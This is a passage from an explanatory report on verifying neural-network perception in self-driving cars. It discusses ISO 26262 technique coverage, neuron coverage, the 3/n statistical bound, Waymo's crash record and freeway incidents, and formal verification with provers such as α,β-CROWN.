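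In hand-written software, most of the decisions that matter are branches in the code. In a network, they depend on the values in W, which a coverage tool treats as data. Decision trees are an exception among trained models because each learned question corresponds to a branch, so Salay and Czarnecki consider branch coverage and MC/DC directly applicable to them.

### Fault injection

Engineers can also introduce faults deliberately to see whether a system tolerates them. In a network, they can cut connections or change weights at random, and Salay and colleagues consider the method directly applicable. It can show whether the car would still detect a pedestrian after a memory error corrupted a weight, or whether a monitor would at least flag the error.

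Trying every fault is rarely practical. A network with ten million 32-bit weights has 320 million bits, any of which could flip. If each trial takes a hundredth of a second, testing every single-bit flip on one image takes 37 days. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) calls brute-force fault injection impractical for complex automotive chips and suggests using a learning algorithm to choose which fault to try next.

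Fault injection would not test what the network has learned even if trials were easier to run. It compares a damaged network with the intact one, so the trained weights serve as the standard of correctness. If the intact network already misses people in reflective clothing, the damaged one can miss them too without the comparison showing an error. Salay and colleagues also regard a randomly changing connection as a conventional software fault. The faults they consider specific to machine learning lie in the network's structure, the learning algorithm or the training set. Developers could inject some of these faults, for example by mislabelling a few pedestrians, but they would have to retrain the network for each trial.

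### How much of Part 6 remains

Salay and colleagues counted 75 techniques in Part 6, of which 34 apply to individual units and the rest to the software architecture. They sorted the unit-level techniques into those that work unchanged on a machine-learning component, those that need adapting and those that do not apply. About 40% (roughly 14) did not apply. Many of the highly recommended techniques remained usable, but mostly at the lower ASILs, where the risk is smaller.

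A year later, Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods. The difference matches the eight coding guidelines, which the earlier count apparently left out. This time they asked how many methods would remain if a component lacked either interpretability or a specification. They also separated testing from verification, which here has a narrower meaning than usual and covers methods such as inspection and static analysis, but not tests. For each type of method and each ASIL, written a, they calculated a score:

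S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Both sums run over all methods m of that type. R(m, a) is 2 if Part 6 highly recommends the method at ASIL a, 1 if it recommends it and 0 if it makes no recommendation. C(m) is 1 if the method still applies and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of recommended methods that still apply, with highly recommended methods counting double.

A toy list of three verification methods, with invented recommendations, shows how this works for an unreadable network with a full specification. Semantic code analysis translates a component into an equivalent form that tools can analyse. Salay and Czarnecki think this translation is possible without interpretability.

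| Method | C(m) | R at ASIL B | R at ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Walkthrough | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Semantic code analysis | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At ASIL B the score is 1/(1 + 1 + 1) = 0.33. At ASIL D it is 1/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.25, because the lost inspection counts for more. The average is 0.29. Salay and Czarnecki averaged over all four ASILs and obtained these results for the real list:

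| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Specification available, component not interpretable | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Component interpretable, no specification | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Opacity alone removes about three quarters of verification but hardly any testing, so testing has to carry most of the load.

The figure of 0.97 makes testing look stronger than it is, because it reflects whether engineers can carry out the tests, not how much they can learn from them. A missed pedestrian in a test image does not lead engineers to a faulty weight, and a network can pass a test for the wrong reason. Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers establish why each test passed or failed, and they acknowledge that this requires some interpretability.

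The 0.97 also assumes a full specification, which nobody has for "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki do not score a component that lacks both a specification and interpretability, but their results set an upper limit. A method that is unusable when one of these is missing stays unusable when both are, so at most 0.26 of verification and 0.52 of testing would remain. A partial specification, such as a height limit, would recover some of the lost tests.

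These numbers depend on how the researchers classified each method, and some of their choices are debatable. For example, they rule out back-to-back tests, which compare a design model with the code made from it, but a developer who compresses a network to fit the car's chip can run a similar test by giving the original and compressed versions the same images. The formula also gives equal weight to all highly recommended methods, however many mistakes each one finds, so a score of 0.26 does not mean that developers would find 26% of the mistakes.

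Both studies assessed the 2011 edition. In the 2018 edition, ISO renamed the "software unit testing" clause "software unit verification", so the boundary between the two columns may have moved. A new count would probably give somewhat different scores, but inspections would still need something a person can read.

### Reading the methods by their purpose

Salay and colleagues partly agree with the objection that these counts take the standard too literally. They find that Part 6 is biased towards languages such as C and would make even mature alternatives, such as functional programming, hard to accept. They recommend that the standard specify the intent and maturity of techniques instead of their details. For example, the rule against reusing variable names exists to prevent confusion that could hide bugs, so the standard could instead require accepted techniques for making a component clearer.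 Part 6 already allows some flexibility, since developers whose structural coverage is too low may give a rationale instead of adding tests.

This is a good answer to much of the 40%. A rule about pointers has no meaning for a network, but that does not make the network more dangerous, so counting such rules exaggerates the problem.

The loss of verification is harder to dismiss. An inspection is meant to help someone understand a component well enough to find mistakes in it. A technique that achieved this for a network would make the network interpretable, so reading the standard by intent still runs into the original obstacle, the lack of interpretability. Sparse autoencoders are a candidate, but they would struggle to meet the maturity condition.

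Structural coverage falls somewhere in between. Engineers use it to assess whether the tests are complete and to show that the component has no unintended functions. Another measure could in principle do the same without anyone understanding the network, provided it was related to the network's errors.

### End-to-end driving leaves no units to check

Both studies assume that developers use machine learning only inside individual components, as in SMIRK. An end-to-end network instead learns the entire mapping from sensor data to steering commands or a planned route.

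Salay and colleagues argue that an end-to-end network has no unit level in the usual sense. Researchers might find a part of the network that detects pedestrians, but that part emerged during training and could change arbitrarily after retraining on slightly different data. The layers cannot serve as units either, because they are a general framework for computation and do not each have a driving function. The 34 unit-level techniques in ISO 26262 therefore have no separate component to apply to. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end networks.

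Even requirements-based tests are harder to apply to a purely end-to-end network. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, testers can see that its output has no box for her. They can also see when an end-to-end car wrongly fails to brake, but the network may have missed the pedestrian, predicted that she would stop, or computed a path around her. Testers have no intermediate output to compare with a requirement about pedestrians.

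Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* that fixed interfaces let engineers check each module separately and update one without approving the whole system again. A single network for everything lacks this advantage, which makes software updates difficult. They add that checking modules separately is not enough when perception, prediction and planning depend on one another, because each module can meet its specification while their interaction still produces bad driving.

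Many current end-to-end systems have some internal structure. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes systems such as UniAD, which has recognisable stages for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction. Engineers can test the output of the detection stage, so it is too strong to say that such a system has no units. But developers optimise these stages together to produce a good driving plan, and retraining can change all of them at once, so a good test result for the detection stage in one version may not hold for the next.

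Researchers have begun to organise safety arguments for end-to-end driving systems without relying on separate components. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), which includes a case study of an end-to-end system, divides the argument at its top level into requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment. Engineers still need evidence about the network for each phase. Mathematical proof offers little so far. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) describes formal verification of end-to-end driving under realistic disturbances as largely unexplored.

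Carmakers are adopting end-to-end systems anyway. *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Mercedes-Benz plans to use the British company Wayve's end-to-end system in production cars within two years. According to TimesLIVE's *The startup teaching cars to drive like humans, not computers* (2026), Tesla moved to an end-to-end model a few years ago, and Nissan is still assessing the safety of Wayve's system before a planned launch in Japan. Wayve's engineers argue that conventional safety rules are a weakness because programmers cannot write rules for every unusual situation. That is a reasonable argument about how well the car drives, but it does not give an assessor another way to check the network.

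Some companies combine both approaches. Waymo, which also uses programmed rules and maps, told Reuters that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale". Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026) describes how Nvidia runs a conventional driving system alongside its end-to-end one, with an arbitration layer that chooses between their planned paths. Engineers can apply much more of Part 6 to hand-written rules, and to the arbitration layer if it is also ordinary code. But the conventional system has to recognise pedestrians too, and if both systems miss the same person, the arbitration layer may have no safe path to choose.

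## Why testing inputs and outputs cannot cover camera images

If engineers cannot inspect a perception network, they have to rely on running it and checking its outputs. A common argument holds that this can never be enough, because a camera can produce far more images than anyone could test. The argument has five steps:

1. A camera can produce far more images than anyone can test.
2. Testers therefore run a sample and infer how the network will treat the rest.
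3. That inference needs a reason to think that the network treats untested images like the tested ones.
4. With ordinary code, the reason comes from reading the code. Nobody can read a trained network in this way.
5. Test results alone therefore do not establish how the network will treat the images that nobody tested.

The first step gets the most attention because the numbers are so large, but the argument depends more on the third and fourth.

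### Counting the images

A colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels has three values per pixel, or 6,220,800 values in all. In an 8-bit image, each value is one of 256 levels, so the number of possible images is

256^6,220,800 ≈ 10^14,981,000

or roughly a 1 followed by 15 million zeros. SMIRK's smaller images still allow a number with 2.6 million digits. A million computers that each tested a thousand images a second for a billion years would get through only about 3 × 10²⁵.

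Ordinary software also has more inputs than anyone can test. For example, SMIRK's time-to-collision program divides a distance by a speed, and engineers can verify that division without testing every input. If each is a 32-bit number, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs, and testing them all at a million a second would take almost 600,000 years.

Even without the images that no camera on a road will ever produce, there are far too many to test. Nearly all of the 10^14,981,000 possible images look like television static and can be left out. But if each value in one ordinary street photograph can either stay the same or rise by a single level, that photograph alone has about 10^1,870,000 versions that people could not tell apart.

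All those copies amount to a single case for a person, and testing every one would be pointless if the same were true for the network. That is less certain, since the steering network in Pei and colleagues' study turned left for one image and right for a slightly darker version of it.

### When one test can stand for many

Testers of ordinary software handle large numbers of inputs by grouping them into equivalence classes, as they can for the four-second threshold in SMIRK's time-to-collision program. The size of a class hardly matters if testers can see from the code that the component handles every input in the class the same way. They cannot see this from a network's weights for a class like "adults in clear daylight".

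Testers could instead try to group images into classes by how the network processes them. In a network that replaces negative totals with zero, each neuron is either on or off for a given image. All images that produce the same pattern of on and off neurons go through the same weighted sums. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a criterion called safety coverage, which requires one test for each pattern, as computationally intractable. One of the small networks in its experiments, which only reads handwritten digits, has 152 hidden neurons and therefore 2¹⁵², or about 6 × 10⁴⁵, conceivable patterns, although many of them may never occur.

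Even one test per pattern would leave gaps. The network applies the same sums to two images with the same pattern, but their pixel values differ, so one pedestrian may score just above the detection threshold and another just below it. Testers would also struggle to find images for the untested patterns because, as Willers and colleagues observe, it is largely impossible to interpret the regions into which a network divides its inputs.

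Still, the fourth step of the argument is too strong if it means that testers have no reason to generalise. A network that finds 95% of pedestrians in new images evidently treats many of them alike, whatever the mechanism. That result is evidence about most images like those in the sample, but it does not let testers conclude from one detected adult that the network will detect every adult in clear daylight, as they could with a readable rule. They need another way to decide which images to test and how far to trust the results.

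### Covering the factors of a scene

The most natural approach is to list the factors that make a scene easy or difficult, such as weather, lighting, pose, clothing and distance, and to test the network under each. The list can start from the ODD.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten factors with five values each give almost ten million combinations (5¹⁰), and fifteen give about 30 billion. Testers can reduce the work by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. Ten factors have only 1,125 such pairs, and a few dozen well-chosen scenes can include them all. But a network might detect a person lying on a dry road at dusk, lying on a wet road in daylight or standing on a wet road at dusk, and still miss a person lying on a wet road at dusk.

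The list can also omit an important factor. Before the IIHS tests with reflective strips, a tester might have varied the colour of a pedestrian's clothes and the street lighting without thinking of the strips. The test report would still have shown full coverage of the chosen factors.

A more basic difficulty is that the factors describe scenes, but the network receives pixels. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish the distribution of conditions in the ODD, which people describe in terms such as weather and road type, from the distribution of sensor data. "An adult standing 30 metres away under an overcast sky" is one combination of factors but includes countless images, with different coats, faces and backgrounds. Some variation comes from the car itself. Willers and colleagues mention cameras that sit at slightly different angles because of manufacturing tolerances or differences between car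 models.

Abrecht and colleagues conclude that a description of the ODD can only be coarse, because the possible pixel combinations are practically infinite. They recommend using the description to plan where and when to collect data, and leaving the finer details to chance. This favours recording in many real situations over using a test track or simulator. A simulator can show a pedestrian in every listed pose and kind of weather, but the coats and wet asphalt it renders are limited to what its programmers put in.

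Willers and colleagues propose a second step after the scene factors, in which engineers look for gaps in the raw data. For example, they could train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers from which it can approximately rebuild the image. They could then sample from these lists to look for kinds of image that the data set lacks, which might reveal a gap that nobody had thought to name. However, the autoencoder is itself a trained network, and the pedestrian detector may treat two images very differently even if the autoencoder places them close together.

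Scene coverage is therefore much more useful for finding gaps in a test set than for proving that the set is good. If a test set has no wheelchair users at night, it clearly has a gap. Adding a hundred of them covers that item on the list of scenes, but the network may still fail to detect the next one.

### Covering the neurons

Testers can measure how much of the network the tests exercise, instead of describing the scene. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a replacement for code coverage. A neuron is covered if its value exceeds a threshold, often zero, for at least one test image. The intuition behind such measures is that fewer bugs should remain undetected if the tests cover more of a network's behaviour (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*).

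Neuron coverage is too easy to achieve. Sun and colleagues note that a few images from the training set can bring it to 100%. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose each of 10,000 neurons is on for half of all images, independently of the others. After k images, the expected number of neurons that have never been on is 10,000/2ᵏ, which is about ten after ten images and about 0.01 after twenty. Real neurons are not independent and some rarely switch on, so actual numbers will differ, but coverage still rises quickly because each image switches on many neurons.

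Activating a neuron also does not show that the related behaviour has been tested. If a neuron responds to legs, one picture of a person walking is enough to count it as covered. The tests may never include a person whose legs are hidden behind a parked car, where a network that relies on legs could miss the person.

Sun and colleagues tried to fix this with stricter measures modelled on MC/DC. One of them, sign-sign coverage, considers pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. To cover a pair, testers need two images between which both neurons switch on or off, while no other neuron in the first one's layer does. The tests must show that the first neuron can affect the second, much as MC/DC tests must show that each condition in a program can affect the decision it belongs to.

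They applied this measure to ten small networks that read handwritten digits with at least 97% accuracy. A search program generated tests that covered 87% to 100% of the pairs in each network. Depending on the network, 6% to 19% of the test pairs were adversarial examples, meaning two almost identical images that the network labelled differently.

Those results support using the stricter measure to guide the search for errors, but not to judge whether testing is complete. In the two networks that reached 100% coverage, 9% and 12% of the test pairs were adversarial. The network with the lowest coverage also had the smallest share of adversarial pairs, while the one with the largest share had 99.7% coverage. Ten small networks are too few to establish a general relationship, and these shares are not failure rates because the search deliberately looked for nearly identical images. Still, a developer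 could not have used coverage alone to decide which network to trust. Plain neuron coverage had an even weaker link to errors. Sun and colleagues could reach a high value with a few of their tests that exposed no errors.

Any such method also needs a way to tell whether the network's output is wrong. Sun and colleagues had no definition of the correct answer for every image, so they assumed instead that an image very close to a correctly labelled one should receive the same label. This avoids having to label the new images, but it limits the search to images very close to those the developers already have. For example, a search that starts from pedestrians in ordinary coats will not find one wearing reflective strips.

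### From failure-free tests to a failure rate

In statistical testing, testers draw a random sample of situations and use it to estimate how often the network fails, as a pollster estimates an election result without asking every voter. The precision of the estimate depends on the size of the sample, not on the number of possible images. This fully answers the first step of the argument, provided that the sample meets certain conditions.

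Suppose that the network fails in each trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers who have seen no failures can ask which values of p this result makes implausible. With the usual 95% confidence level, they rule out any p for which a failure-free run would happen less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies

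(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 failure-free trials, the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%.

The bound is very useful for modest requirements. To support a miss rate below SMIRK's limit of 7%, testers need about 43 pedestrians without a miss. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) gives the example of a lane-keeping assistant that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours, because a driver with hands on the wheel can correct it. By the 3/n bound, demonstrating that rate takes about 3,000 failure-free hours, which ten cars driving around the clock would complete in less than two weeks.

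Without a driver to correct mistakes, the requirement has to be much stricter. Suppose it allows one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Treating each hour as a trial gives p = 10⁻⁸, so

n ≈ 3/10⁻⁸ = 300 million hours

A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need 34 years. A single failure in that time would raise the required total to about 474 million hours.

Werling and colleagues call this the "Approval Trap". Their paper describes the safety framework for BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They propose to escape the trap through redundancy. In their example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light) detect the person. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians. After allowing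 for the uncertainty in such small counts, the estimated miss rates are p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. The car fails to brake if two or more sensors miss the same person, which has the probability

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

Engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate by testing only the complete system, which is 100 times as much data as testing the sensors separately requires.

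The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues state as an assumption for a first analysis. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 is hidden from both the camera and the lidar by the same cause, such as heavy spray. The car's true failure rate is then at least nine times the calculated one, and there is a 90% chance that 1,000 encounters would include no such case. Physical differences between sensors make shared failures less likely, and engineers can look for the remaining ones if they understand the causes. They have much less reason to assume that two unreadable networks fail independently, especially if both learned from similar data.

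### What the 3/n bound assumes

The derivation takes one line of algebra, but it relies on conditions that camera data often violate.

**Independent trials.** Consecutive camera images show the same people in nearly the same positions, so they are not independent trials. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If the network makes no mistakes in that hour, setting n to 36,000 would give a failure rate below 0.01%. But if the car passed 40 pedestrians, n is closer to 40 and the bound is about 7%. Driving the same route again adds less new information than driving a route through another town.

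Similar images also cause a problem when some are in the training set and others are in the test set, because the network is then tested on near-copies of images it has already learned from. Willers and colleagues warn about this and about reusing a test set. Developers tend to keep adjusting a network until it does well on the test data, which in effect turns the test images into training images. The test results then overestimate how well the network will do on the road.

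If one pedestrian in 1,000 is in a situation where the network always fails, a test with 1,000 random pedestrians has a 37% chance of missing that situation altogether. The bound remains valid because it only limits the failure rate to 0.3%, but even a rate that low may be unacceptable if the failures are severe.

Road traffic makes this worse because it has so many kinds of rare situation. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, and each occurs once in a million encounters. Together they make up one encounter in 1,000. After 100,000 encounters, testers would on average have seen fewer than 100 of the 1,000 kinds, most of them only once. Statisticians call it a "heavy tail" when rare events are together too common to ignore, and Abrecht and colleagues consider such tails a particular challenge for collecting data.

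Testers can seek out rare situations on purpose, for example by staging them on a test track. Willers and colleagues point out that this conflicts with random sampling, on which the failure estimate depends. There is a partial remedy. If testers know how common each kind of situation is, they can measure the failure rate in each kind separately and combine the results:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

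where pᵢ is the failure rate in situation i and wᵢ is the share of encounters in which it occurs. This makes much better use of a limited number of tests. But the testers need a list of the situations and a good estimate of each share, so the method can't measure the risk from situations that nobody has thought of. Willers and colleagues add that it is hardly possible to know in advance what will be a rare and critical case for a network.

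The bound applies to situations drawn from the same distribution as the tests. When that distribution changes (distribution shift), old results become less informative. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters. Many data sets contain none, so a network would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian, although someone on a scooter moves much faster. Images can also change because the camera ages. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods by Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), lists further causes, including changes in weather and camera set-up and special events such as a carnival or a cycling race.

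**An unchanged network.** Retraining changes the weights, so the new network is strictly speaking a different component, for which n is zero. When engineers update a conventional program, they can often show that the change affects only one function and keep their evidence for the rest. With a network, they can't tell from the weights which behavior has stayed the same. The fifty networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test images, but one network's accuracy on pixelated images did not reliably predict another's.

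Developers should run the new network on all their old recordings, because this catches many errors the update introduced. However, they probably trained the new network on some of the failures in those recordings, so good results on the recordings are weaker evidence than good results on fresh data.

### Driving records as a reply

All of this concerns what developers can establish before release. A fleet on the road provides a different kind of evidence, and that evidence is the best reply to the argument that testing cannot establish safety.

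Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Compared with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, they were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. Seven crashes injured a pedestrian, compared with the 93 expected at the human rate.

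The human rate comes from police reports and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates, with more weight on the districts where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, Waymo also adds an estimate of crashes not reported to police, which is about 32% of the total. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

Researchers outside the company have reached a similar conclusion. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. During those years, companies had to report even very minor incidents, so the researchers read each crash report and judged whether a human driver would have told the police. Sixty-four of Waymo's driverless crashes met that standard, a rate per mile 68% lower than that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

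The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars may therefore do more of their driving on slow streets, where crashes tend to be less severe. Waymo's own comparison adjusts for district but not time of day. It is hard to see how such differences could account for seven crashes that injured pedestrians instead of 93.

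This evidence avoids most of the difficulties with tests, because nobody had to define a pedestrian, list the factors of a scene or interpret a network's weights. The cars met situations on the streets as often as they naturally occur, including some that no tester would have thought of. Anyone who claims that a car with unreadable networks cannot be shown to drive more safely than people has to explain why these results do not show it.

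The record is still too short to measure the rarest outcomes. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Even if a fleet covered 271 million miles without a given type of event, the 3/n bound would show only that the rate is below one in 90 million miles. At an assumed average of 20 mph, the record amounts to about 14 million hours, less than 5% of the 300 million hours in the earlier calculation.

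### From the vehicle to one network

A crash record is evidence about a whole vehicle and the service it operates in. Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, and can get help from a human agent in unusual situations. If the camera network misses a pedestrian whom the lidar detects, the car stops and the error does not appear in the crash statistics. A car can therefore have a good crash record with a mediocre camera network. That record is not good evidence for the safety of another manufacturer's car that relies on a similar network without radar and lidar.

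Many crashes also have little to do with perception. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and better pedestrian detection would have prevented few of those.

To learn about the network itself, engineers would need to record its individual misses. In a fleet with several kinds of sensor, they can look for people whom the lidar detected and the camera network did not. That would give a failure rate for the network in real traffic, though it would leave out anyone whom both the lidar and the network missed.

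### A new software version

Waymo's total also combines many versions of its software. The company says that splitting the miles into smaller groups would reduce the statistical power of the comparison, and that recent versions account for a larger share of the miles because the fleet has grown.

Suppose that a new release of Waymo's software has driven five million miles. According to Waymo's published rates, human drivers would have been in about 19 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars, at their average rate, in about three. If the update had made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, the company could detect the change. If it had doubled the crash rate, the increase from about three crashes to seven could easily be chance. Waymo's average rate predicts only about 0.05 serious-injury crashes over the same distance, so the company could not detect even a large increase in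 those.

Waymo uses a safety framework and safety case, separate from its crash record, to decide whether new software is ready for release. It later uses the crash record to check whether that process works. This is sensible because a long run of good results gives some reason to trust the company's development process, and therefore its next release, but those results don't test the new weights.

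### A new place

The comparison applies to ordinary streets in a few American cities. It excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and the company acknowledges that these cities get almost no snow. Early results from a new city can also be uninformative. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small. Waymo's figures up to June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin.

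Driving on freeways tested how well Waymo's record on city streets applied there. According to ynet's *איבדו שליטה*, at least 13 Waymo cars drove into closed freeway construction zones in April and May 2026, seven of them in the San Francisco area on one day. Waymo recalled the software of nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. Lautier reports in *Waymo retire ses robotaxis de toutes les autoroutes après deux incidents* that the software had ignored signs announcing closed ramps, and that an update appeared to have solved the problem by late July.

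On 5 November, three driverless Waymos entered a closed construction zone on US 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets.

The cars may have detected the cones and signs correctly and then planned a bad route, so these incidents do not show that a perception network failed. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything, so the incidents do not invalidate the record on city streets, but they also would not have appeared in the injury statistics even if those had included freeways. A car can repeatedly enter an area where people are working on foot without affecting its crash rate until it hits someone. The repeat in November also shows how hard it is to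 confirm a fix for a rare situation, since just over three months without a known recurrence was not enough.

### Unknown scenarios under SOTIF

ISO 21448 calls for developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and then to keep checking that estimate in the field, but it does not require them to test every image. The standard therefore already allows for the conclusion of the five-step argument. The practical question is how well developers can estimate a risk whose causes they have not identified.

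Random driving suits this because it samples unknown scenarios without anyone having to name them. It can be enough for a fairly common hazard. In the earlier example, the car was allowed one unintended braking event per five million kilometres. By the 3/n bound, demonstrating this takes 15 million kilometres without an event, or 150,000 kilometres for each of 100 test cars, which is expensive but possible. For much rarer hazards, the required distance is more than any manufacturer could drive before release.

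Developers also face a conflict between measuring unknown scenarios and removing them. If a test car misses a pedestrian in an unusual coat, the scenario becomes known, and the developers should retrain the network to handle it. But the retrained network has no test record yet, so the more problems they find and fix, the fewer kilometres the final version will have driven.

The alternative is to divide the vehicle's allowed risk among its components and test each against a less demanding target, as in the example with three sensors. Werling and colleagues criticise ISO 21448 for recommending this at higher levels of automation while giving only vague guidance on how to do it. Developers need to know how errors in one component affect the rest of the car and which components tend to fail together. For a camera network, they need to know something about why it misses people as well as how often.

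No amount of testing before release can settle whether a driverless car is safe, so much depends on monitoring afterwards. IIHS considers the current federal data system inadequate for tracking a large expansion of driverless cars. Companies in the United States must report their crashes but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but the other companies in the IIHS study do not, so the researchers could count those companies' crashes but not calculate their crash rates.

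## What mathematical proof can establish about a perception network

In formal verification, a program called a prover works out mathematically what a network does for every input in a set, including images nobody has tested. The prover needs the network's weights, but nobody has to know what they mean. Formal verification is therefore the main challenge to the claim that perception networks are hard to verify because people cannot read them.

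The task has three ingredients: a network F, a set X of inputs and a property P of the output. The prover tries to show that

for every x in X, F(x) satisfies P

It either finds a proof, finds a counterexample (an input in X whose output violates P) or runs out of time.

For image networks, X is usually a small neighbourhood of one labelled image x₀. It contains every image in which no value differs from the original by more than a limit ε:

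|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

P then requires the correct class to keep the highest score throughout X, a property called local robustness. With ε = 1/255, each value in an 8-bit image can rise or fall by one level. One successful proof covers all these versions of the image, far more than anyone could test, so engineers don't need to infer the result for this set from a sample.

### A proof about two neurons

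A very small network shows how provers work. ReLU is the function that replaces negative values with zero, and the network computes

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. A million random tests would find no violation, but they wouldn't prove that none exists.

The simplest method, interval bounds, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers:

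1. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1.
2. After ReLU, each lies between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum y therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This is correct but too loose to prove the requirement. The calculation does not account for the two differences being opposites, which means they can never both be positive.

Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ solves the problem. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second term is zero and y = x₁ − x₂. Otherwise the first term is zero and y = x₂ − x₁. Both differences lie between 0 and 1, so the true range of y is 0 to 1 and the requirement holds. The proof does not require identifying y as the distance between the two inputs.

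A third method, linear bound propagation, expresses the bounds as formulas in the inputs. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using that line for both terms gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, so the prover reaches the exact upper limit without splitting. At z = 0 the line allows a value of 0.5 although ReLU(0) is 0, and in larger networks such gaps can add up from layer to layer. When the bounds are too loose, the prover splits on a neuron, calculates tighter bounds for each case and sets aside any case that already satisfies the property. This is called branch and bound. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools combine it with linear bound propagation on graphics processors.

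### Why the cases multiply

A neuron needs to be split into two cases only if it is undecided, meaning its total is positive for some inputs in X and negative for others. With n undecided neurons, there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, which is about a billion for thirty neurons and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. A larger ε generally leaves more neurons undecided, so the amount of computation depends on the size of the input set as well as the size of the network.

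Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. An algorithm that solved every such problem quickly would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems, for which none are known. Sälzer, Alsmann and colleagues (2022) note in *Verifying And Interpreting Neural Networks using Finite Automata* that verification remains NP-complete even for very shallow networks with simple requirements.

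The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and take the clause "a or b or not c". The expression

1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

equals 0 if the clause is false and 1 if it is true. A network can contain one such neuron for each clause, plus a few that rule out inputs other than 0 and 1. Asking whether its output can reach a certain value then amounts to asking whether all the clauses can be true together.

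Rewriting the network in another form doesn't avoid the difficulty. Sälzer and colleagues translate a network exactly into a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads the network's inputs and outputs digit by digit. Some checks on the automaton are fast relative to its size, but it can be exponentially larger than the network.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many individual problems are much easier. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools solved all 100 of the competition's logic puzzles of this kind, which had up to 100 variables each.

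### What provers can solve

The same tool, α,β-CROWN, won both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

The overall figure says little about cameras, because nearly a third of the problems concern small sentence classifiers with only 30 inputs. These are the winning tool's results on some more relevant problems:

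| Problems | Year | Numbers per input | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 2026 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2026 | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
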